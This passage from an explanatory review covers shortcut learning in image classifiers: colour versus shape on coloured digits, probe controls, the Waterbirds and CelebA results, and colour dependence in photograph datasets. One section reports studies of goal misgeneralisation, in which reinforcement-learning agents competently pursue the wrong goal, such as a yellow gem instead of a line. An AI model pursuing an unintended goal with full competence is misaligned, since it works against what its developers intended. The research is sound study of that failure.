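- On the matching images, which are a share λ of the total, the correct class gets probability λ, which is 1 − λ short of certainty.
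- On the exceptions, which are a share 1 − λ, the correct class gets 1 − λ, which is λ short.

The average shortfall is λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ). This shortfall is what drives the rest of the network to learn shape. If colour were unrelated to class, the shortfall would start at 1/2, so the shortcut multiplies the initial learning signal for shape by

4λ(1 − λ)

This factor is 0.64 when colour matches on 80% of the images, 0.19 at 95%, 0.02 at 99.5% and 0 at 100%. The exact values don't apply to ColorMNIST, which has five classes, but the pattern is similar. Accuracy after retraining fell by only about two points between 80% and 95% matching, then by another 11 points between 95% and 99.5%.

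A network can still learn from a weak signal if it trains for long enough. Given unlimited new examples, the networks of Qiu and colleagues eventually learned the harder rule even when the easy one was right 99% of the time. Some signal may remain even when the easy rule is always right, because a network would need infinitely large scores to be certain of its answer, and it may learn something about shape before it has finished learning colour. This could explain why the network trained on 7s and 9s beat its control.

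Difficulty also matters. Telling a 7 from a 9 takes much the same stroke detectors as telling a 0 from a 1, but telling a car from a truck takes different detectors. The studies agree fairly well on images where the digit perfectly predicts the vehicle. Shah and colleagues found that networks did not use the vehicles, and Kirichenko and colleagues found no more vehicle information with their probes than with the control.

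The groups also used different baselines for their probes. A score of 77% is high compared with 20% for guessing, but low if an untrained network would have scored 85%. The same score could therefore support both the claim that shape can be read from the network and the claim that training made it less readable.

Label noise can change the result again. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) used two-part images of vehicles and digits, and made each half disagree with the label on 0% to 20% of the training images. They took a network trained on ImageNet and refitted its last layer to recognise the vehicles, both before and after training the network on the two-part images. Training on these images raised the refitted network's accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the vehicles matched the label more often than the digits did, but could lower it by as much as 12 points when the digits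 matched more often.

This matters for the original Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which colour predicts the training labels more reliably than the digit does. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that standard training could make the digit harder to recover on that dataset. In ColorMNIST, by contrast, the digit always gives the right label, so the 77.3% is not an estimate for the 2019 networks.

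There is strong evidence that standard training teaches the harder feature when the training set contains exceptions and shape is the more reliable cue. One of the best examples uses CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender. Only 1% of the training portraits show blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on CelebA from random weights, without pretraining. Retraining its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

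When the link is perfect, the evidence is much weaker. The 7s and 9s are the only case here where a network clearly beat a control trained on the shortcut alone. Hermann and Lampinen also found cases where shape became less readable than it was before training.

### Controls for a probe

A probe's score needs to be compared with the scores of other probes fitted in the same way to the same images but with different inputs. At least three of these comparisons are useful for coloured digits.

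The first replaces the activations with the raw pixels. If a probe fitted to the pixels does as well as the one fitted to the trained model, the trained model's score is no evidence that it did anything useful with shape. Park and colleagues included raw pixels and two randomly initialised networks among their ten sets of image features, and warn that these can do surprisingly well on simple tasks.

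An untrained network of the same design shows how much the architecture provides by itself. It should have the trained model's starting weights, if the researcher saved them. If the model started from weights learned on other photographs, the comparison should use those weights. Izmailov and colleagues refitted only the last layer of such a network on the CelebA portraits and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%, although the earlier layers had never trained on them. When the earlier layers were also trained on the portraits, the best result was 92.2%. The corresponding gain on a dataset of birds was also small, from 88.2% to 92.9%. Most of what the probes could read was therefore present before the networks trained on data containing the shortcut.

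The third control is a network trained only to name the colour of randomly coloured digits. It is trained on the same strokes and learns the same colour rule as the model under test, but shape never helps it predict the label. If the model under test gets a higher probe score than this control, the link between shape and label must have affected what the model learned.

These invented scores show how to read the comparisons for ten classes:

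| Raw pixels | Untrained network | Trained on colour alone | Model under test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 78% | 97% | Training made shape easier to read. |
| 80% | 85% | 78% | 84% | The label's link with shape helped to preserve shape information, but did not improve on the starting network. |
| 80% | 85% | 78% | 78% | Shape is readable, but there is no sign that the model learned it. |

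The probe's training data should also be limited, because with enough labelled images a probe may learn most of the task by itself, which would hide differences between good and bad features. One way to check this is to train a whole network from scratch on the probe's images. When Kirichenko and colleagues did so on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 88.3% for retraining only the last layer of the existing network. A network could therefore learn much of that task from the balanced images alone. On the birds, training from scratch reached only 35.6%, compared with 93.1% for last-layer retraining, so most of the useful information must have come from the existing network.

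ColorMNIST's retraining set contained a tenth of the MNIST images. That is several thousand images, enough to train a fairly good digit classifier from scratch. A more revealing test would fit each probe with 10, 100 and 1,000 images per class and plot the accuracy. Features that represent shape well should give high accuracy with few examples, while raw pixels would need more.

The number of activations matters too, because a probe with more inputs has more freedom to fit its training images. To check this, Park and colleagues compressed their features to 128, 256 or 512 numbers and varied the penalty on large weights. Neither change altered their main result.

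A low probe score needs a positive control, such as the same probe fitted to a network that was trained on randomly coloured digits and so had to use shape. The researcher should also probe several layers, since a network may represent shape in its middle layers and lose it before the output.

### Present, learned and used

It helps to separate three claims about shape, because each needs different evidence:

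| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Shape information is present in a readable form | A linear probe beats chance on new images with random colours |
| The model learned it during training | The probe also beats the same probe on the starting network and on a network trained on colour alone |
| The model uses it | Changing the shape while keeping the colour fixed changes the model's output |

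Finding readable shape information inside a model doesn't show that the model learned it or uses it. An untrained network can contain such information, but it has not learned anything, and its random output layer would turn that information into correct answers only by chance. Showing that a model uses shape also doesn't prove that it learned the relevant features in its latest training, because they may have come from earlier training on other images.

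Park and colleagues give an example of a model whose features contain information that a classifier barely uses. They trained two classifiers on frozen features from ViT-B/16, an image network, using photographs with patterns laid over them. In the first classifier's training images, the pattern matched the class half the time. The second classifier's training images were of lower quality, and the pattern always matched. The two scored almost the same on matched images, 89.4% and 89.1%, but when object and pattern conflicted, the first got 72.5% right and the second 3.7%. Both used features from the same frozen network, so the difference came from what the classifiers had learned to do with them.

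In their experiment with patterned digits, they also measured how easily shape could be read from each of the ten sets of features. This strongly predicted how well classifiers did on conflicting images, as long as the pattern had been unreliable when the classifiers were fitted. The two measurements should agree in that case, because a linear classifier fitted to the features is itself close to a shape probe when the pattern is unrelated to the class.

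The condition about unreliable patterns matters more, because when the pattern always matched the digit, the classifiers got almost none of the conflicting images right, even though shape was easy to read from some of the features they were fitted to. A good result from a shape probe can therefore predict how well a model would do after its last layer is refitted on balanced data, but not which cue the model uses now.

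## Interpreting a model that can use shape but follows colour

Model B, one of the invented models above, scored 91% on grey digits and 12% on colour-swapped ones. If colour was overriding shape, the simplest explanation is that shape and colour each add to the score for a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total.

Take the red 3s and green 8s again. Suppose the shape of a 3 adds 3 to the score for "3", red adds 8 to the score for "3", green adds 8 to the score for "8", and grey adds nothing:

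| Image | Score for "3" | Score for "8" | Answer | Model's probability for its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 0 | 3 | over 99.9% |
| Grey 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| Green 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 99% |

Shape contributes the same 3 points in every row. That is enough to decide the answer on the grey digit, where no colour evidence opposes it, but on the green digit colour outweighs it by 5 points. The model is more confident in its wrong answer about the green 3 than in its right answer about the grey one, so a system that sends only uncertain images to a person would miss the mistake.

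The contribution of shape varies between real digits. If it follows a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, it is above 0 for 93% of digits, so the model's greyscale accuracy is 93%. It is above 8, the number of points colour adds, for fewer than 1% of digits, so the colour-swapped accuracy is below 1%. If colour added 4 points instead, the greyscale accuracy would stay at 93% but the colour-swapped accuracy would rise to 31%, although the model would be no better at recognising shape.

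### Evidence from birds and backgrounds

The best evidence for this kind of addition comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. In the standard training set, only 240 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50, starting from weights learned on ImageNet, on several versions of this dataset. They then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

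| Training images | Ordinary test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third row shows the same pattern as the model with 91% and 12%. After training on images in which bird and background were perfectly linked, the network got only 38.4% right on its worst combination of the two. With the background removed, it did almost as well as the network trained on unrelated backgrounds.

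The network in the last row never saw a background in training, so it can't have learned the shortcut, but it still lost 20 points on ordinary images. Some of the loss in the other rows may also come from distracting backgrounds. The fairest comparison for 38.4% is the 91.9% in the first row, from a network that had seen the backgrounds in training but gained nothing by using them.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the roughly additive scores mentioned earlier by comparing one network's scores for the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone for each test image. The bird-only scores tracked the whole-picture scores more closely than the background-only scores did.

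A second experiment makes the 38.4% harder to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks to name the background, with the bird as the shortcut. When bird and background always match in training, this task is the same as naming the bird, because every image gets the same label either way. Yet worst-group accuracy for naming the background was 36.1%, and it rose to 92.7% with the bird removed.

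The two results are consistent if we treat the two networks as one. Bird and background conflict in two kinds of image, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The network gave the bird's class for 38.4% of images of one kind. It gave the background's class for 36.1% of the other kind, and so the bird's class for 63.9%. Averaged over both kinds, it gave the bird's class about 51% of the time. When the cues disagreed, the network seems to have favoured one of the two classes, whichever cue supported it.

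Worst-group accuracy is only the lowest cell of the table, so the 38.4% does not show that the model generally favoured the background over the bird. Establishing a preference requires the follow rates for every combination of class and colour.

The 94% also depends a lot on the earlier training on ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on the standard Waterbirds images from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting the last layer raised it only to 53.9%. A network trained from scratch on a few thousand images may not be able to use the bird at all.

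### Testing whether shape and colour add up

Bird and background occupy different parts of the picture, so a researcher can show either one alone. A digit's colour can't appear without some strokes to carry it. The alternative is to show every digit in every colour and check whether a change of shape has the same effect in each:

1. Copy each held-out digit in all the training colours and in grey.
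2. Record the model's raw scores, not its probabilities. Probabilities bunch up near 100%, which hides large differences between scores.
3. For each image, calculate s, the score for "3" minus the score for "8".
4. For digits i and j and colours c and d, calculate

D = [s(i, c) − s(j, c)] − [s(i, d) − s(j, d)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the shape when the colour is c, and the second is the same effect when the colour is d. If the effects of shape and colour add, D is close to 0 for every choice of digits and colours.

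Grey belongs in the grid because colour could also win by suppressing shape. These two invented models have identical answers on all three test sets. The numbers are values of s, so a positive number means the model answers "3":

| Colour | Adding model, shown a 3 | Adding model, shown an 8 | Suppressing model, shown a 3 | Suppressing model, shown an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 11 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
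| Green | −5 | −11 | −8 | −8 |
| Grey | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

Both models get every matched and grey digit right and every swapped digit wrong. In the first model, changing a 3 to an 8 lowers s by 6 in every colour. In the second, the same change lowers s by 6 in grey but has no effect in red or green. Comparing red with green gives D = 0 for both models, so only a comparison with grey can distinguish them.

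To repair the adding model, a researcher can recover the shape by subtracting the average score for each colour. This doesn't work for the suppressing model because its output contains no information about shape when the digit has a colour, so the researcher would have to look for that information in the inner layers.

If D is small, a further check is to estimate the effect of each colour on half the digits and use it to predict the swapped scores of the other half. Gradually fading the colours towards a grey of the same brightness is another test. An adding model should switch from the colour's class to the shape's class once colour contributes less than shape. If colour's contribution is proportional to its saturation, a model with contributions of 3 from shape and 8 from colour would switch at 3/8, or about 38%, of full saturation. Even if the contribution isn't proportional, the fade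 shows how strong a colour has to be to override shape.

### Why colour gets the larger weight

One reason is that colour may predict the training labels better. If two cues make independent errors, the correct way to combine them is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p contributes

log(p / (1 − p))

In Colored MNIST, the digit matches the training label 75% of the time, which contributes 1.10 in log-odds, and colour matches it 85% of the time, which contributes 1.73. When the two cues agree, the contributions add up to 2.83, so the label they both indicate has a 94% probability. When they disagree, colour's contribution is larger by 0.64, so the label it indicates has a 65% probability. Kamath and colleagues derived the same two percentages. On this scale, a contribution of 3 is appropriate for a cue that is right about 95% of the time, and a contribution of 8 for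 one that is right 99.97% of the time.

This can't explain a preference for colour when both cues are always right, as with the red 3s and green 8s. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* therefore separates predictivity, how reliably a cue indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract it. In its main experiments, each example was a list of 100 numbers carrying two cues. The researchers could amplify one cue without changing how well it predicted the label.

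When the two cues were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was the less reliable cue. The bias grew with the number of layers and was much weaker in networks without nonlinear units. In a version with pictures, a circle and a square each carried one cue, and ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape. At a size ratio of 4, it did so even when the larger shape was the worse predictor.

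Those pictures varied the size of an object, so they don't directly compare colour with shape. In a coloured digit, both cues occupy the same pixels. But a network can find the colour by comparing total red with total green, while recognising a digit accurately takes several combinations of pixels, so colour is probably the more available cue for plain coloured digits. On a textured object in varied light, the difference in availability may be much smaller.

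Availability affects how early a network learns a cue. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this with the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. The table can be split into independent patterns, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. In the simplest case, the error along a pattern shrinks over time t as

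e<sup>−ηλt</sup>

where η is the learning rate. If the pattern for colour has ten times the eigenvalue of the pattern for shape, then by the time the colour error has fallen to 1%, the shape error has fallen only to 63%.

Their analysis covers linear networks trained on clusters of examples. Most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut matches the label, and the few exceptions form small clusters. The patterns for the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also keep a larger influence after training has finished. When the directions of the clusters are at right angles, the final weight on cluster k is proportional to

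π<sub>k</sub>m<sub>k</sub> / (v + π<sub>k</sub>m<sub>k</sub>²)

Here π<sub>k</sub> is the cluster's share of the examples, m<sub>k</sub> is its distance from the origin, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose m = 1 and v = 0.5. A cluster with 47.5% of the examples gets a weight of 0.49, and one with 2.5% gets 0.05. If v were 0.001, the weights would be nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96, so the majority's advantage depends on the variance within clusters.

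Lim and colleagues also show that limiting a network's confidence by penalising large output scores, a well-known remedy, doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In their linear analysis, a very strong penalty leads to the same boundary between classes as training with squared error, and that boundary still favours the shortcut.

To check the theory on photographs, the researchers measured availability in a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and the CelebA portraits. The shortcut labels predicted the true classes less well than the true labels did, but they were more available. The network's predictions also matched the shortcut labels better than the true ones, but this is not independent evidence, because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting those predictions.

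On a two-class Colored MNIST, Li and colleagues found that the network relied more on colour early in training but more on the digit later. Adding random noise to the pixels strengthened the bias towards colour, even though the noise carried no information about the class. Using smaller batches, which makes each training step noisier, weakened it. They assume in their mathematical explanation that the network already contains separate parts for colour and shape. They also assume that the true feature always gives the right label, so the explanation doesn't cover the original Colored MNIST, in which some labels are flipped.

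Ordinary training settings can also change the preference a great deal. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the standard Waterbirds images with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size, image augmentation and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, but after they refitted the last layer, it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. The settings hardly affected how well the bird could be read from these networks, but they did affect how much it counted in the answer.

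### When more training data helps

More data can overcome a colour preference that comes from availability, but not one that comes from predictivity. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested standard training on several versions of Colored MNIST with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. Colour matched the label on 80% to 90% of training images and 10% of test images.

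One version of the dataset has no flipped labels. Each digit was given a random colour, and the coloured image was then kept or discarded, with a higher chance of being kept if its colour matched its class. The digit always gives the right label, so shape is a better predictor than colour. Colour is the better predictor in the original version, which has flipped labels.

| Training images | Test error, no flipped labels | Test error, original version |
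|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3% | 78.0% |
| 10,000 | 15.8% | 74.7% |
| 60,000 | 8.2% | 72.0% |

These are error rates, so accuracy in the first version rose from about 53% to 92%. If the network is always right when the cues agree, its accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9q, where q is the share of conflicts in which it follows shape. On that assumption, q rose from 0.47 to 0.91.

With 1,000 images, only about 150 break the colour rule, few enough for a network to memorise. With 60,000, about 9,000 break it, and learning the digits is probably easier than memorising the exceptions. In the original version, following colour remains the best policy however many images there are. The value of q, calculated with the formula for Colored MNIST given earlier, rose only from 0.18 to 0.28.

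### The yellow gem and the red line

The most thorough study of a preference for colour over shape concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning to find objects in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible. They consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous, because the agent can use its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

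In one experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. In test mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting trials where it had to cross the line to get there. Nothing in the training had determined whether the goal was "the line" or "the yellow thing".

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, using over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. They first found a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for yellow may therefore have arisen because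 it could not see the red line.

They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, in which each colour channel is either 0 or 255. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They measured two things on 1,000 new mazes per agent:

- **Capability** was the average number of steps needed to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 and a randomly moving one about 96.
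- **Preference** was how often the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time by accident, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

Capability here means that the agent can find its way to an object. An agent could walk straight to the yellow gem without having learned to tell a gem from a line by shape. A greyscale test on digits, by contrast, would show whether a model can tell the shapes apart.

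In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which also determined the training mazes. When the agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became less able to reach either object.

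The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose is that the agents learned to detect the goal through a particular colour channel:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent could find the yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on red can't detect the green line in that channel, so it goes to the yellow gem. For an agent that relies on green, the green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in that channel, so its choice must depend on something else, possibly shape.

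The channel account must also explain why the red line didn't divide the agents in the same way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected the textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread over the channels. When they trained another 100 agents with black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, these agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference.

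If the account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but the relationship explained only 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape.

Another result counts against the account. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only the red channel. They expected these agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, but about half chose the gem, and the researchers have no explanation. Perhaps some agents treated anything in the green channel as evidence against the goal, which would make a yellow line less attractive than a red gem, but nobody has tested this.

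Finally, they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which fills all three colour channels, and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so training with just five or ten seeds would almost certainly not have produced such an agent.

### Choosing the swaps

The green line shows why a test on one pair of colours can mislead. People see yellow as a single colour, but a network receives three numbers and can use any of them. Suppose a classifier learns from yellow 3s and blue 8s on black. Three different colour rules would fit the training images perfectly, and none of them uses shape:

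| Test image | "3 if the red channel is filled" | "3 if the green channel is filled" | "8 if the blue channel is filled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Red 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Green 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Cyan 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The blue 3 is the complete swap, and every rule gets it wrong. On the red 3, two of the rules give the right answer, so a researcher who tested only red 3s might conclude that the model follows shape. Testing red 8s would expose the mistake, because those two rules would also classify them as 3s.

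A sound test therefore starts by swapping the training colours completely, using all the shifts described earlier. Colours that share only some channels with the training colours can then help show which colours the model classifies as "yellow". The results for each pair of colours should stay separate, for the same reason as the results for different seeds.

If the model adds up evidence from shape and colour, its preference should vary with the image, even without differences between channels. A shape worth 3 points loses to a bright green worth 8 but beats a pale green worth 2. Similarly, a clearly written 1 may outweigh a colour that a badly written 8 does not. "Follows colour" therefore describes how a particular trained model behaves with particular colours and shapes, and retraining with another seed may change that behaviour.

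### Three meanings of "it has learned shape"

Researchers can mean at least three things when they write that a model has learned shape, and a model may satisfy one without the others:

| Meaning | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| It can use shape alone | High accuracy on greyscale images | Using the model on greyscale input |
| Shape can be decoded from it | A probe succeeds on randomly coloured images | Trying to refit the last layer |
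| Shape wins in conflict | High shape-follow rate on swapped images | Using the model where colours change in the ways tested |

The first meaning suggests a cheap repair that needs no training, which is to convert every image to grey before the model receives it. Consider the model that scores 99% on matched images, 91% on grey ones and 12% on swapped ones. If a share m of the images in use have their training colours and the rest have swapped colours, its accuracy in colour is

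0.99m + 0.12(1 − m)

This is above 91% only if m is greater than about 0.91, so greyscale is the better choice if more than about 9% of images will have swapped colours. If nearly all will keep their training colours, converting them would lower accuracy by up to 8 points. The conversion must also use the same formula as the greyscale test, since another formula could give the digits a different brightness.

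If shape can be decoded from the last hidden layer, the model may be repairable, but it is not yet safe to use on images with changed colours. Retraining the last layer worked fairly well on ColorMNIST, even when colour perfectly predicted class in the original training data. However, this retraining needs labelled images in which colour is unrelated to class.

Of the three results, only a preference for shape when shape and colour conflict directly supports using the model unchanged on coloured images. This result also depends most on the colours in the test. The agents that chose a green line over a yellow gem would have passed a test for shape preference, yet most agents from the same group chose the gem over a red line. Before relying on such a preference, a researcher should test the exact trained network that will be used, with the colours it is likely to be shown.

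Adding exceptions to the training data may be better than any repair afterwards. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to run to the end of a level instead of to a coin, because the coin was always at the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. The equivalent for coloured digits is to include some green 3s and some red 8s, though the share needed will depend on the network and the number of images.

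## Photographs, robot policies and vision-language models

A digit's colour has nothing to do with which digit it is, so a classifier that relies on colour is making a mistake. In photographs, however, colour can help identify the subject. Ripe tomatoes differ from unripe ones mainly in colour, and birdwatchers identify many species by their plumage. If a model does worse on grey photographs, it may have learned a shortcut, or it may be missing evidence it ought to use.

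### When colour is good evidence

A colour-swapped test set properly measures a model's preference between shape and colour only if colour is not part of what defines the class. One way to check is to ask whether an expert would change the label after seeing the recoloured object. A green 3 is still a 3, but a ripe tomato recoloured green looks unripe, so a ripeness classifier that changes its answer is right and the original label is now wrong. Birds are harder to judge, because recolouring can produce something that resembles another species or no species at all.

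Greyscale images keep their labels, but some no longer contain enough information to identify the object. A researcher can estimate the highest achievable accuracy on these images by training a reference network or by having people classify the same pictures.

Useful and misleading colours can also occur in the same dataset. In photographs of stained tissue, some colour differences may come from a disease and others from the dye a particular laboratory uses. Differences due to the disease would still help the model at another hospital, but those due to the dye could mislead it. Greyscale conversion removes both, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which the model was using.

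### Six sets of photographs

The 2020 experiments by Singh and colleagues show how much the effect of colour varies between datasets. These are the scores of a ResNet-18 trained from random weights on normally coloured photographs, with channel rotation providing the wrong colours:

| Dataset | Classes | Normal | Grey | Wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
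| Oxford-IIIT Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 37 | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (varied objects) | 100 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (varied objects) | 200 | 40.9% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Oxford Flowers | 102 | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |

(The paper prints the Tiny ImageNet row under the name STL-10, apparently by mistake.)

The order is the same in every row, but the size of the drop varies widely. The network kept 91% of its normal accuracy on grey images from STL-10 but only 18% on grey flowers. Singh and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has almost as many classes as the flowers and the network kept 51% of its accuracy there. Two other standard networks, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2, showed a similar pattern across the datasets, so the photographs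 seem to matter more than the network's design.

Birds and flowers are also the datasets where colour is most likely to be good evidence, so some of the loss may have been unavoidable. The other training methods in the same paper help to show how much:

| Training | Birds: normal | Birds: grey | Birds: wrong colours | Flowers: normal | Flowers: grey | Flowers: wrong colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
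| From random weights | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 77.4% | 31.0% | 17.6% | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Pretrained, with random colour changes | 75.1% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 97.5% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| Pretrained, with random colour changes and channel switching, then normal colours | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |

The network in the last row classified 85.4% of the greyscale flower images correctly, so those images contain enough information for at least that score. Most of the first network's fall from 92.0% to 16.9% was therefore avoidable. For birds, the best greyscale score was only 45.4%, and these results don't show how much a better network could recover.

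Pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on grey images for all six datasets, but it didn't always make the network less dependent on colour. On STL-10, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 88.1% on normal images and from 64.1% to 80.6% on grey ones, so the network kept 91% of its accuracy when colour was removed, with or without pretraining.

The networks trained on images with switched channels also reversed the usual order, doing better on wrong colours than on grey on all six datasets. Wrong colours were already familiar to them from training. Switching channels also keeps the boundary between a red petal and a green leaf, for example, which greyscale conversion may erase. The 69.9% accuracy on wrongly coloured birds is therefore a poor measure of how well the network uses shape. Training with switched channels also lowered accuracy on normally coloured birds from 77.4% to 71.5%, perhaps because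 the network had learned to ignore some useful colours.

### Texture and background in grey photographs

Shape is almost the only cue a model can use to recognise a plain grey digit on a black background. A greyscale photograph also contains texture and background, so a model can recognise a cat by its fur or a boat by the water around it without using the outline of either.

Singh and colleagues also tested BagNet-9, which demonstrates this problem. It adds up evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels, ignoring their positions, so it can't recognise an object by its overall shape. It lost accuracy on grey images from every dataset, but relatively little on STL-10 and the pets. Local texture and small pieces of edge must have been enough for many of its correct answers. Wrong colours again lowered its accuracy more than greyscale did.

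Other tests can help separate the remaining cues:

| Test | What changes | What remains | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | The object becomes solid black on white | The outline | The image looks unfamiliar, and many objects share an outline |
| Patch shuffling | Square tiles of the image change places | Colour, texture and small parts | The tiles create new edges |
| New background | The object appears in front of another scene | The object itself | Cutting it out may leave visible edges |
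| Shape–texture conflict | One object's outline has another object's surface | Both cues | The surface may carry colour and pieces of outline as well |

A high score on silhouettes is strong evidence that a model can use outlines, but a low score is weak evidence that it can't, for the same reasons as a low greyscale score. For patch shuffling, the relevant measure is the fall in accuracy. Accuracy will fall a lot for a model that relies on the parts being in their proper places, but should fall little for one like BagNet-9, because most of the small patches it uses stay intact inside the larger tiles.

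### The case against conflict images

Burgert and colleagues prefer patch shuffling and similar tests to shape–texture conflict. One of their objections is that the "texture" in conflict images includes colours and fragments of outline, because software makes the images by transferring the style of one photograph to another. If the image shows an aeroplane with the texture of a clock, a network that seems to follow the texture may be following the clock's colours or pieces of its rim.

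They also point out that the texture usually covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A network that adds up evidence across the image therefore gets more evidence for the texture's class, regardless of which cue it relies on in ordinary photographs.

Neither objection applies to a clean colour swap on digits, because the researcher changes only the colour, and shape and colour occupy the same strokes. The objections are mainly reasons to be careful with the well-known texture results.

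Removing one cue at a time has its own problems. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds block-like edges and that smoothing leaves some texture behind. Pretraining may also have included similarly altered images, which would make the network look less dependent on the removed cue.

### How newer networks do

To compare people with networks, Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs in 16 broad categories and altered them in four ways. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept:

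| | Greyscale | 3 × 3 tiles shuffled | 6 × 6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 85.9% | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% |
| EfficientNet | 98.7% | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| CLIP | 98.4% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

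CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. On grey images, CLIP and EfficientNet kept almost the same share of their accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the smaller tiles, CLIP kept 75.8% and EfficientNet kept 24.0%. EfficientNet depended far more on how small parts fit together, which could not have been learned from the greyscale results.

The 12 networks kept between 86% and 99% of their accuracy on grey images. Singh and colleagues found much larger losses for birds and flowers. Better training explains part of the difference, as the two versions of ResNet-50 show. The task was also much easier, since colour matters less for telling a dog from a boat than for telling two finches apart, and a ResNet-50 had classified most of the pictures with high confidence. The results therefore don't show that newer networks have stopped using colour to identify birds.

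Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from several ordinary photograph datasets, leaving only shape, texture or colour. Accuracy was highest with shape alone, lower with texture alone, and close to chance with colour alone. With coloured digits, by contrast, colour alone can give a perfect training score.

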